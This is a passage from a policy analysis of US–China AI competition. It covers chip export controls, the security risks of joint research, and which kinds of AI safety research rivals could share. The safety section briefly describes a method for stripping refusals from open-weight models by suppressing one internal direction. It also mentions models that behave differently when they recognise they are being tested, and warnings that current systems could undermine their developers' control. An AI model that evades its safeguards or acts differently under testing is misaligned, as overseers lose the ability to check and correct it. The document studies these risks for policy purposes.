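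The November 2026 rule tightened controls on rented chips. It followed the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and ABC News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is further evidence of the Treasury's growing say over technology.

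The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about as much as 760 H200s provide. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train V3, more than two and a half times the threshold, so the rule would cover a rental of that size. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

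Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Morrison Foerster calls Commerce's assertions about the legality of rentals made before the rule "contestable", and data-centre owners who thought those deals were legal may well challenge them.

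The same rule formally abolished a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. US policy has thus moved further towards controlling hardware rather than models.

### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to the large gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers. Some of that gap exists because American companies have far more money to spend. But Chinese companies' attempts to get round the controls suggest that the rules do limit them. Few would rent servers in Malaysia, or build software to secretly collect answers from American models, if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home.

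The opposing argument is that controls shield Chinese chipmakers from competition. A chip designer improves by selling products, hearing complaints and spending the revenue on the next version. If Alibaba can buy Nvidia's best chips, it has little reason to buy weaker Chinese ones, so a ban gives Chinese suppliers customers they would have struggled to win. The main evidence is the low demand for the H200 since January. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China built its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

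Low orders are ambiguous, though, because Beijing held up purchases of the H200. Chinese companies kept using American chips abroad, so they probably wanted more than their government let them buy. China had made self-reliance in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the AI controls. If it turns down good American chips even when Washington offers them, looser controls may do little to slow its own industry. Critics can answer that the 2022 controls convinced Beijing not to depend on American suppliers, and that an offer four years later could not change its mind.

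Both effects are probably real, but they work on different timescales. The shortage limits what Chinese laboratories can train this year, while Chinese chipmakers need years to turn their boost into competitive chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", but he gave no figures and was defending his own government's policy. If he is right, the controls give the US a long period with more computing power. If Chinese chips catch up in two or three years, the US will have given up sales and influence for a short advantage that distillation will have partly eroded. Chip controls were still a major dispute when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and they remain outside the talks on AI safety.

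### What a ban on joint papers would change

A US ban on all joint papers, which would go well beyond current proposals, would have affected 141 of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. Chinese and American researchers could still have read the other 5,149, including each other's. Many of the 141 projects would have gone ahead anyway, with authors from one country or as separate papers from each. The ban would not have affected most of the 106 papers that used Llama.

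A ban would also miss the people with the most valuable knowledge about frontier models, because they work for companies that publish little about their methods and rarely write papers with anyone in the other country. The knowledge Moonshot would most like to get from Anthropic isn't in a joint paper with a university, and if the September advisory is right, Moonshot got some of it another way.

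A ban on joint projects would still stop the exchange of knowledge that is hard to get by distilling a model's answers or renting chips. Partners on a joint project tell each other every week which experiments failed and why a training run keeps crashing, often months before they publish. They also share data that neither side would release, such as hospital scans, and they train students. For most AI research, losing this would probably delay China by months on particular problems, with little visible effect on the gap between the best models. It would also delay the US, which would lose access to a research sector that now publishes far more papers than its own.

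That estimate depends on the other routes staying open. If American companies learn to block distillation, the new rule closes off rented chips, and Chinese developers stop publishing their weights, then joint research will make up a larger share of what still crosses the border, and a ban would matter more than one would today. The estimate also gives all joint papers equal weight. A project on a subject with direct military uses, in which one partner knows something the other could not have read or bought, might matter more than the remaining 140 combined.

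## Whether joint research creates a security risk

The argument for restricting joint research depends on four claims:

1. Joint work gives Chinese institutions knowledge they would not otherwise get, or would get much later.
2. Some of that knowledge helps to build weapons, watch people or break into computers.
3. China gains more from the work than the United States does.
4. Restrictions would stop the transfer at an acceptable cost.

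New knowledge is dangerous only if it has a harmful use. Even if a joint project taught a Chinese team a great deal about translating novels, it would do no harm. Which country gains more matters less than the other claims. If joint work made a Chinese missile more accurate, few people in Washington would be less worried because an American laboratory had also learned something.

Most of the public evidence comes from the House Select Committee on China, which the House set up in 2023 to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee campaigns for tighter rules, so it is not a neutral source. Its reports are still useful because they identify many of the papers, grants and institutions, which others can check.

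### How the committee counted papers

Majority-party staff of the committee and the House education committee wrote *CCP on the Quad* (2024), the report that attacked joint institutes such as Berkeley's in Shenzhen. Among papers from 2014 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese institution, they found 8,829 that credited the Pentagon with funding and 185 that credited a US intelligence agency. The yearly number had fallen since its peak in 2018, but they still expected more than 500 in 2024.

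AI and autonomy accounted for 695 of the Pentagon-funded papers, or about 8%. Georgetown University's data show more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, so Pentagon money supported perhaps 1.5% of them. (The two counts define AI differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

The report describes the "vast majority" of the 8,829 papers as advanced research on dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. Its chart sorts them into 16 strategic technologies, and the counts add up to 8,829, so the chart has no category for papers without strategic importance. The second-largest category is biology and biotechnology, with 1,759 papers.

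In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Fox in the Henhouse* repeated the exercise for June 2023 to June 2025. It found about 1,400 papers, more than 700 of them with partners in what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. The committee's figures are inconsistent. Its announcement of the report, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gave about 800 papers with defence partners, and *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* later gave a total of about 2,400.

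The announcement also put the funding behind the projects at more than $2.5 billion. That figure is a poor measure of how much money went into joint work, because one grant usually pays for several papers, some of which may have no Chinese author.

The definition of a defence partner has a larger effect than any of these discrepancies. It includes the Chinese armed forces and weapons makers, but also about 60 universities that China's defence science agency, SASTIND, helps to supervise. Tsinghua and Peking are among them, so a proof written with a Tsinghua mathematician counts the same as an experiment run with a weapons laboratory. *CCP on the Quad* also cites a narrower figure from the US Navy's criminal investigators, who examined 5,000 Pentagon-funded papers from 2019 to 2024. About half involved the defence base, broadly defined, but only 85 collaborations, or under 2%, were with China's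 main nuclear weapons complex.

A coauthored paper shows that its authors worked together, and the funding note shows that at least one of them had Pentagon money for related work. Neither shows whether the money reached China, who taught whom, or what anyone did with the result. Some of the papers may not be joint US–China work. *Fox in the Henhouse* lists a 2023 paper on robot swarms by authors from Beihang University and elsewhere, but names no American university. The money came from ONR Global, the US Navy office that funds research abroad, so the other authors may have worked in a third country.

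### Skill that papers leave out

Since the Reagan years, US policy has left "fundamental research", meaning work intended for publication, unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The reasoning is that a rival can read the paper anyway. *CCP on the Quad* objects that researchers also pick up practical know-how that never reaches the paper but often turns a finding into a working device. The House Select Committee on China's *From Ph.D. to PLA* adds that calling research "fundamental" means only that it is intended for publication, not that it is safe.

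The objection is a good one, and the best examples are in aerospace and materials. According to the House Select Committee on China, by 2019 a Duke University professor was running a joint aerodynamics laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, a defence university in Xi'an. One of the Chinese professors in the partnership had studied under the Duke professor from 2009 to 2015. A researcher learns far more from six years in a laboratory than from its published papers, and this one went on to lead several defence projects.

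In an older Duke case, from 2006, a laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that hid objects from microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the laboratory to work with one in China, and the Duke faculty agreed. The student then allegedly passed on unpublished research, and the Chinese side published some of the findings before Duke could. In 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of similar materials, which the committee thinks are "likely" for the J-20 fighter. A rule against joint papers would not by itself have removed the student's access to the research, because the student already worked in the American laboratory.

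The main AI case in *CCP on the Quad* concerns a professor who worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 to 2020 and received at least $30 million in US federal grants over three decades. Some of the work was on surveillance and intelligence robots for the Pentagon. In 2017 the professor founded an AI company in Los Angeles and soon moved it to China. The company grew to more than 200 people, many of them from UCLA, and raised over $60 million from Chinese state-owned enterprises. Its patents include a method for recognising the same pedestrian in different images and videos.

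By late 2020 the professor was back in China full-time, held chairs at Tsinghua and Peking, and had founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The institute hired more than 30 scientists who had trained at leading American and British universities, many of them former members of the professor's UCLA group.

The report overstates some details. It says the professor was already helping to develop "next generation military technologies" in 2004, but its footnote says the professor founded an institute for academic exchange that year, and that the institute joined China's 863 Program only in 2008. The report also calls 863 a military programme, but 863 funded a great deal of civilian research too.

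The case shows a large transfer of skill, but this happened because people took jobs in China. The professor would have taken the same expertise to Beijing without writing a joint paper. A ban on joint work would mainly affect the ties that remained after they moved. These include at least seven recent papers by BIGAI researchers with funding from the US Navy's research office, DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for advanced research) or both.

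### Civil–military fusion

Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that prompted the 2020 visa restrictions, makes it easier for knowledge that reaches a Chinese university to reach the army. Under this policy, civilian and military organisations share people, laboratories and technology. *CCP on the Quad* says the policy applies to every Chinese institution that does research, but divides universities into four groups by how closely they work with the military.

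| Group | Examples or number | Tie to the military |
|---|---|---|
| Military universities | National University of Defence Technology | Part of the armed forces |
| "Seven Sons of National Defence" | Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology | About half of research spending goes to projects with clear military uses |
| Universities that SASTIND helps to supervise | About 60, including Tsinghua and Peking | Mostly civilian, with some defence laboratories |
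| Civilian universities with defence features | More than 150 universities hold security credentials | A defence laboratory or permission to do secret work |

Up to half of the doctoral graduates of the Seven Sons take jobs in the defence sector. The committee can reasonably assume that the military will get useful knowledge from a joint project with one of these universities.

That assumption is much weaker for Tsinghua or Peking, where thousands of researchers do no military work. American universities also do research for the Pentagon, as the committee's count of Pentagon-funded papers shows. By a similar standard, a Chinese official could describe UCLA or MIT as part of the American defence base. But an American university can turn down a Pentagon grant, while the Chinese state could require any of the country's roughly 3,000 universities and colleges to take part in fusion.

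### The AI papers in the House reports

*Fox in the Henhouse* connects several AI papers to military or police uses, mostly by citing the Chinese partner's other work. A 2025 paper by researchers in Texas and Arizona and at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities concerns Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices under uncertainty. Such a model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. The aim is to find the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average.

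The committee says such models have "direct defense applications", which is true, but they also have direct applications in warehouses and hospitals, and students learn them from textbooks. Better evidence of military interest is the title of the US Navy grant, which mentions mission planning for swarms of autonomous systems. Even so, the title describes the whole grant and doesn't show what this one paper taught Beihang. (NASA also helped to fund the work, and the committee suspects a breach of the law that restricts NASA's cooperation with China. If so, the project was illegal whether or not it was dangerous.)

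A 2023 paper from the University of Michigan and Beihang University comes closer to a military use. It studies how to search for a moving target using a plan fixed in advance, which could help a group of drones find something without communicating. The same mathematics could help a coastguard look for a drifting boat. But the subject is narrow, the US Army helped fund the research, and Beihang is a defence university.

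The cyber example is weaker. Two 2025 papers by Washington University in St. Louis and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen concern neural mechanisms. The laboratory runs a cyber range, a simulated network where people practise attack and defence, but the committee describes nothing in the papers that would help a hacker. The surveillance example has the same problem. Rutgers University and Alibaba wrote a 2024 paper on distributed learning, or training a model across many machines. The committee objects because Alibaba has published other work, without Rutgers, on recognising people across surveillance cameras.

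The strongest evidence of a military benefit again comes from outside AI. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". Officials may exaggerate the results of a programme they praise, but this account of China's gains at least comes from a Chinese source.

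No evidence as direct has emerged for a joint AI paper, though a Pentagon review could help to provide some. According to *ICYMI*, a press release from the House Select Committee on China, Under Secretary Emil Michael issued a memo on 9 December ordering a damage assessment of selected cases from the committee's reports. To settle the matter, the review would need to establish what the Chinese partners knew before each project and what they built afterwards.

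### Who gains more

The committee argues that China "wins twice", because it learns from open American laboratories while limiting what foreigners can learn in China. Chinese visitors to the US have almost unrestricted access to libraries and the internet, whereas China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. *CCP on the Quad* also cites a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, in which 26% said they had been unable to see archives they asked for. Archives matter much more to historians than to AI researchers, but the wider complaint about access is fair.

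China's secrecy can also be a reason for American scientists to keep working there. If China hides much of what its laboratories do, a co-author who visits every month may be one of the few Americans who knows which methods a laboratory has abandoned and which students are good. The committee warns that joint papers reveal the direction of American research to China, but American partners can learn about Chinese research in the same way.

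*'All things are in flux'* quotes Lee and Haupt, who found that the US benefits from joint science and that China contributes a growing share of the funding and intellectual leadership. In AI, especially computer vision, an American team may be catching up with its Chinese partners.

The movement of talent probably favours the United States, since most of the Chinese-trained researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed at American institutions. Joint projects help to recruit such people, since a student who has worked with an American professor has a reason to apply to that professor's university. But one researcher who returns to China and founds a leading laboratory may do more for China than dozens of ordinary engineers who stay in California do for the US.

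The claim that China gains more is therefore unproven for AI research as a whole. It is most plausible when the American side is clearly ahead and the Chinese side has a military customer for the result.

### What restriction has cost

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, used criminal law to try to stop the transfer and put both universities and companies under suspicion. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, concluded that prosecutors had found "very little, if any evidence" that trade secrets had reached China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and was writing an opinion piece critical of the initiative, not reporting a count of cases.

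Many investigations of scientists concerned a different offence, failing to report foreign jobs or money. In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China announced the release of more than 700 pages of investigators' files from NSF in *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The files describe undeclared posts, Chinese salaries and places in talent programmes, in some cases over several years. A hidden salary is a good reason to withdraw a grant and investigate further, but it doesn't show that the scientist gave China anything secret.

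The best measure of the cost comes from medicine and biology. In August 2018 NIH asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 US scientists who had written with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had written only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed:

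effect = (change in the China group) − (change in the other group)

The logarithm of average total citations fell by 0.96 in the China group and by 0.87 in the other group. Both fell because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The difference of 0.09 means that the China group's citations fell by about 9% relative to the other group's. After allowing for earlier productivity and other differences between scientists, Jia and colleagues estimated this loss at 10.5%. The number of papers in their main medical database fell by only 2.1%.

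The damage may be smaller than the citation figure suggests, because some of the lost citations may only reflect a smaller audience in China. But Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in journal rankings, which depend much less on that audience. The decline also began in 2019, before the pandemic.

By July 2021 the NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists. The China group was more than 160 times as large, so most of the decline must have come from scientists who were not under investigation. In interviews, scientists described lost grants, trouble finding students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects there. Jia and colleagues also found signs that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States. If so, the investigations may have sent some expertise abroad, the outcome they were meant to prevent. Research fields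 with larger losses grew more slowly in both countries, so Chinese research seems to have suffered too.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers fields closer to AI. The study matched 6,926 US scientists who had at least three earlier papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign co-authors all worked elsewhere. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal money a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. These departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Many scientists changed subject. Gang Chen of MIT, whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

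Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that a clear rule for future grants is different from a criminal investigation of past conduct. A scientist who knows in advance that Beihang is off limits can choose another partner without fear of being investigated for it. The committee's preferred bill, the SIRA Act, would set such a rule by barring the use of federal research money for work with organisations on US government lists.

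A recent Pentagon audit suggests that such a rule would directly affect few projects. In *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, Hollingsworth (2026) reported that the Pentagon had told the universities to end problem partnerships within two weeks or risk their funding. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported that by October they had taken just over 80 "termination-related actions", fewer than three each on average. Some were precautions against partners not on the list. The low number means that little research was lost, but also that there was little left to stop, perhaps because most universities had already moved away from the listed institutions, as the American Council on Education told Hollingsworth.

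JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a different approach in 2024, when NSF asked how to protect sensitive research. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the panel opposed broad controls on whole fields of fundamental research and wanted each project judged separately. Under JASON's proposal, NSF would agree on any protections with the lead researcher and the university before other scientists reviewed the project, according to COSSA's *New JASON Report Advocates for Project-by-Project Approach to Sensitive Research Security*. JASON was nevertheless concerned about China's military use of fundamental research and thought university researchers knew too little about security. NSF's planned ban on work with listed organisations is closer to the committee's approach than to JASON's.

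Judging each project takes time and expertise that many universities lack, while a compliance officer can check a list in minutes. But checking a list doesn't reveal what the researchers plan to do together.

### Two projects compared

Two hypothetical projects show how much that can matter. In one, an American team works with Beihang on software that follows a person from camera to camera. The software turns each picture into a list of several hundred numbers. During training, it adjusts itself until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists, even when one shows the face and the other the back. To find someone on another camera, it searches for the closest list. In the other, an American team and mathematicians at Peking University study learning theory and try to prove how many examples a model needs before its error on new data falls below a given level.

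| Question | Person tracking with Beihang | Learning theory with Peking University |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result public anyway? | The method is, but the footage and working system may not be | Yes, including the proofs |
| Does unwritten skill pass? | A lot, during months of building and testing | Some, mainly to students |
| Who is the partner? | A defence university on the Entity List | A mathematics group at a mainly civilian university |
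| How close is military or police use? | Police could use a working system almost at once | Distant and hard to predict |
| What does each side learn? | How to make the system work on real cameras | New ideas that each could soon have read |

The committee would count both partners as part of China's defence base, but the tracking project looks more dangerous on every question except the last. That one is harder to answer because Beihang's engineers may already know more about tracking people than the Americans do. If so, the American team would learn more and the project would add less to China's abilities. Chinese companies already sell this kind of system, so the extra harm might be small even though the use is unpleasant.

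Swapping the partners helps separate the effect of the subject from that of the university. If the Peking group built the tracking system, the police could still obtain it, and most of the risk would remain. If Beihang's mathematicians worked on learning theory, the paper would give the military little it couldn't read anyway. Some of the students might later work on weapons, but general training in mathematics is easy to get in China. The subject and the skill passed on therefore matter more than the university, although people at a defence university are more likely to use the skill for the military.

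Most of the risk probably comes from a small part of joint work, namely long applied projects that give a partner with military or police customers unpublished data, working code or hands-on training that it could not easily get at home. Joint laboratories and paid second posts deserve more attention than single papers because they pass on skills for years. A ban on work with military universities, the Seven Sons and weapons laboratories would stop much of this with only modest drawbacks, if the government stated it clearly and didn't punish scientists for past projects that were legal at the time. For mainly civilian universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, JASON's project-by-project review fits the evidence better, since most of their joint AI papers carry little risk but a few may carry a lot.

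## Safety research that rivals can share

Neither the United States nor China would gain from an AI system that escaped its developer's control or helped a terrorist build a weapon. Research on preventing this is therefore an obvious subject for joint work. But many safety methods also make models more capable or show developers what to improve, so a joint safety project can help a rival in much the same way as any other joint project.

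### Where safety research also improves models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a model follow instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To correct this, the developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score:

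loss = − log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training corrects the reward model more strongly. Once the scores match people's choices well enough, the developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

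Developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reward a model for refusing to explain bomb-making, which is safety work, or for answering a tax question clearly, which is product development. The procedure is nearly the same in both cases. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as an example of safety research that also improves performance. If an American team taught a Chinese developer to run RLHF well, the developer's models would become safer, but also more useful to every customer, including the army.

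A test for dangerous skills shows the developer what to train for, even though the test itself doesn't change the model. Suppose a cyber test contains software flaws and a program that checks whether the model's attack worked. A developer can collect more flaws of the same kind, let the model attack them thousands of times and reward each success. Biological tests are harder to reuse this way, because no program can check whether an experiment would work in a real laboratory. But a set of expert questions with marked answers contains knowledge that few people have, and it reveals which steps the experts consider difficult.

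Testers also have to draw out a model's full abilities, a process called elicitation, or they will underestimate the danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. That technique is now widely known, but sharing a new one that raised a model's score on hacking would immediately help a rival.

### The risks and the ratings

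Bucknall and colleagues ask how much harm a government or laboratory could do itself by working on safety with a rival. They name four risks:

1. The work advances AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones.
2. It advances the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
3. It exposes sensitive information about something other than AI. A joint study of AI attacks on computer networks, for example, might require each side to describe its own networks.
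4. It gives a partner the chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

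| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

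They conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, though they don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. Verification mostly confirms what one side has already claimed, and protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because a computer that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Evaluations are riskier because they involve elicitation and because tests for weapons skills contain specialist knowledge.

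### From test methods to model weights

The rating for evaluations covers very different projects. Testing whether a model repeats falsehoods in several languages reveals almost nothing sensitive, while a joint test of pathogen design could reveal a great deal. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed exchanges on loss of control, including tests of models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test, then compare its behaviour. This would teach a rival little about weapons. Two countries could also share the software that runs tests and keep their most sensitive questions private.

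Bucknall and colleagues don't include interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, in their ratings. American and Chinese teams can do this work on open-weight models without exposing anyone's secrets. The main danger is that people can use the results to remove a safeguard. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity. When this direction was suppressed, the models rarely refused. Researchers would normally publish such findings, so a Chinese co-author adds little to the danger. Interpretability therefore looks about as suitable for joint work as verification.

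Some verification tools would let one side check a test result without seeing the model. A developer would run an agreed test and publish the score with a cryptographic proof that a particular model had produced it. The other side could check the proof but could not work out the model's weights from it. Ways to verify how much computing power a developer used are at an early stage. Some of these methods would need detailed knowledge of the chips, which is sensitive for both countries. A partner might also build a backdoor into a tool that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

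Incident reporting counts as a protocol. The two sides would need to agree on what an AI incident is, how serious it must be to be reported, and who receives what information. If criminals used an open-weight Chinese model to shut down an American hospital's computers, a useful report would name the model, the time and the kind of target. It could leave out the software flaw, because that information would help others repeat the attack. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommends starting with such "selective sharing", using public information if necessary.

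Bucknall and colleagues want rivals to share standards for protecting model weights but keep their actual security measures secret. Cryptography already works this way, with many countries using the same published ciphers but their own secret keys. Bucknall and colleagues treat these standards as another protocol, but the risk looks higher than the "minimal" in their table. A rival state is among the most likely thieves of an American company's weights, and joint work on a standard would show it which attacks the defenders expect. The two sides' interests also differ, since Chinese companies publish many of their best weights. Both sides would still lose if a criminal group stole a closed model that was good at hacking.

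### Problems with the ratings

Several "minimal" ratings assume that the partners leave out the difficult parts. Protocols are safe if they cover only shared knowledge, and verification is safe if it covers only properties both sides already know about. These limits are sensible, but work confined to what everyone knows may not achieve much. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation, so the table can show where a government risks least but not where it would get the most safety for a given risk.

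Projects within these broad areas also differ greatly, as the two kinds of test above do. JASON's advice to judge research project by project therefore applies to safety research too.

The rating for infrastructure seems too low for the US and China. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is less likely to gain a large, hidden advantage from shared computers, because its partners could see what it was doing. But a cluster large enough for experiments on frontier models would give Chinese teams some of the computing power that the chip controls are meant to withhold, even if everyone could watch them use it.

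A Chinese reader might dispute the rating for protocols. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states use international standards to advance their own interests, yet they rate the chance of harm as "minimal". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept being passively included in rules that Washington alone had defined, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). None of the 22 people who wrote the ratings lists a Chinese institution, so they are partly guessing what China would find risky.

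### What scientists from both countries have produced

Joint US–China safety papers are common by the standards of international work, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. They exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. The ranking does not show whether the tie is strong for two countries of this size. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the six months to spring 2024, but did not count separately those with American co-authors.

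The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The five red lines from the 2024 Beijing meeting were that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive their makers. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting in September 2024, asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and fund independent research on verification.

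The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was more urgent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future, whereas this one warned that some current systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The participants asked developers to give assurances that their models were safe. They also called for verifiable global red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American company xAI, also signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, one of the Chinese developers later accused of distillation.

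At the London meeting in April 2026, the group turned to misuse. Its full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says that the US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model would need testing, and perhaps a delay, before its release, and to put those thresholds in a legal agreement. They asked the leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity but did not ask them to test models together. Hinton had suggested something similar in Shanghai, that each country do its own safety research and share the results, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

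The clearest sign that anyone acted on these statements is a framework for managing severe AI risks, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets red lines for dangers such as self-replication and deception, both on the Beijing list. But Concordia's chief executive and scientists from the laboratory signed the Shanghai statement that same month, so the statements and the framework may reflect the views of the same people.

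There is less evidence of an effect on governments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says the statements informed later official negotiations. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay that favours cooperation, argues that such work rarely reaches policymakers. Its example is a glossary of AI terms that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua wrote together. According to the essay, the glossary's definitions are more precise than the US government's, but nobody is responsible for passing them to the American standards agency. A month after the London meeting, the two governments agreed to talks on much the same danger, but by then Mythos had alarmed officials in Beijing too.

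### Larger reports

The Singapore government brought together a wider group of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. They revised a draft based on earlier research agendas until it reflected broad agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records what they agreed should be studied, but they did not agree to do the research together.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting, in May 2026, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Nobody is listed from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or the US government's CAISI, although staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean government safety institutes contributed. The contributors took part as individuals,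 according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), so they did not commit their employers to anything.

The new edition adds preparing society for AI failures and misuse as a fourth main area of research, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting research often has "little to no competitive cost", and cites Bucknall and colleagues on the parties' mutual interest. This goes further than their paper, which saw a moderate risk of exposing secrets in the area that covers some of these priorities, including harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. Bucknall, Bengio and at least two others worked on both documents, so the new edition is not independent support for the paper.

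The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Countries at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, commissioned the series. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, including China, and three international bodies each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. According to Concordia AI, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential and long-established foreign policy think tank, cited the series in May 2026 when arguing that the US and China should manage AI risks together.

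### Who could test models together

CAISI is the natural American partner for a joint test. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name. It has already tested Chinese models, and in 2024 it worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 before release.

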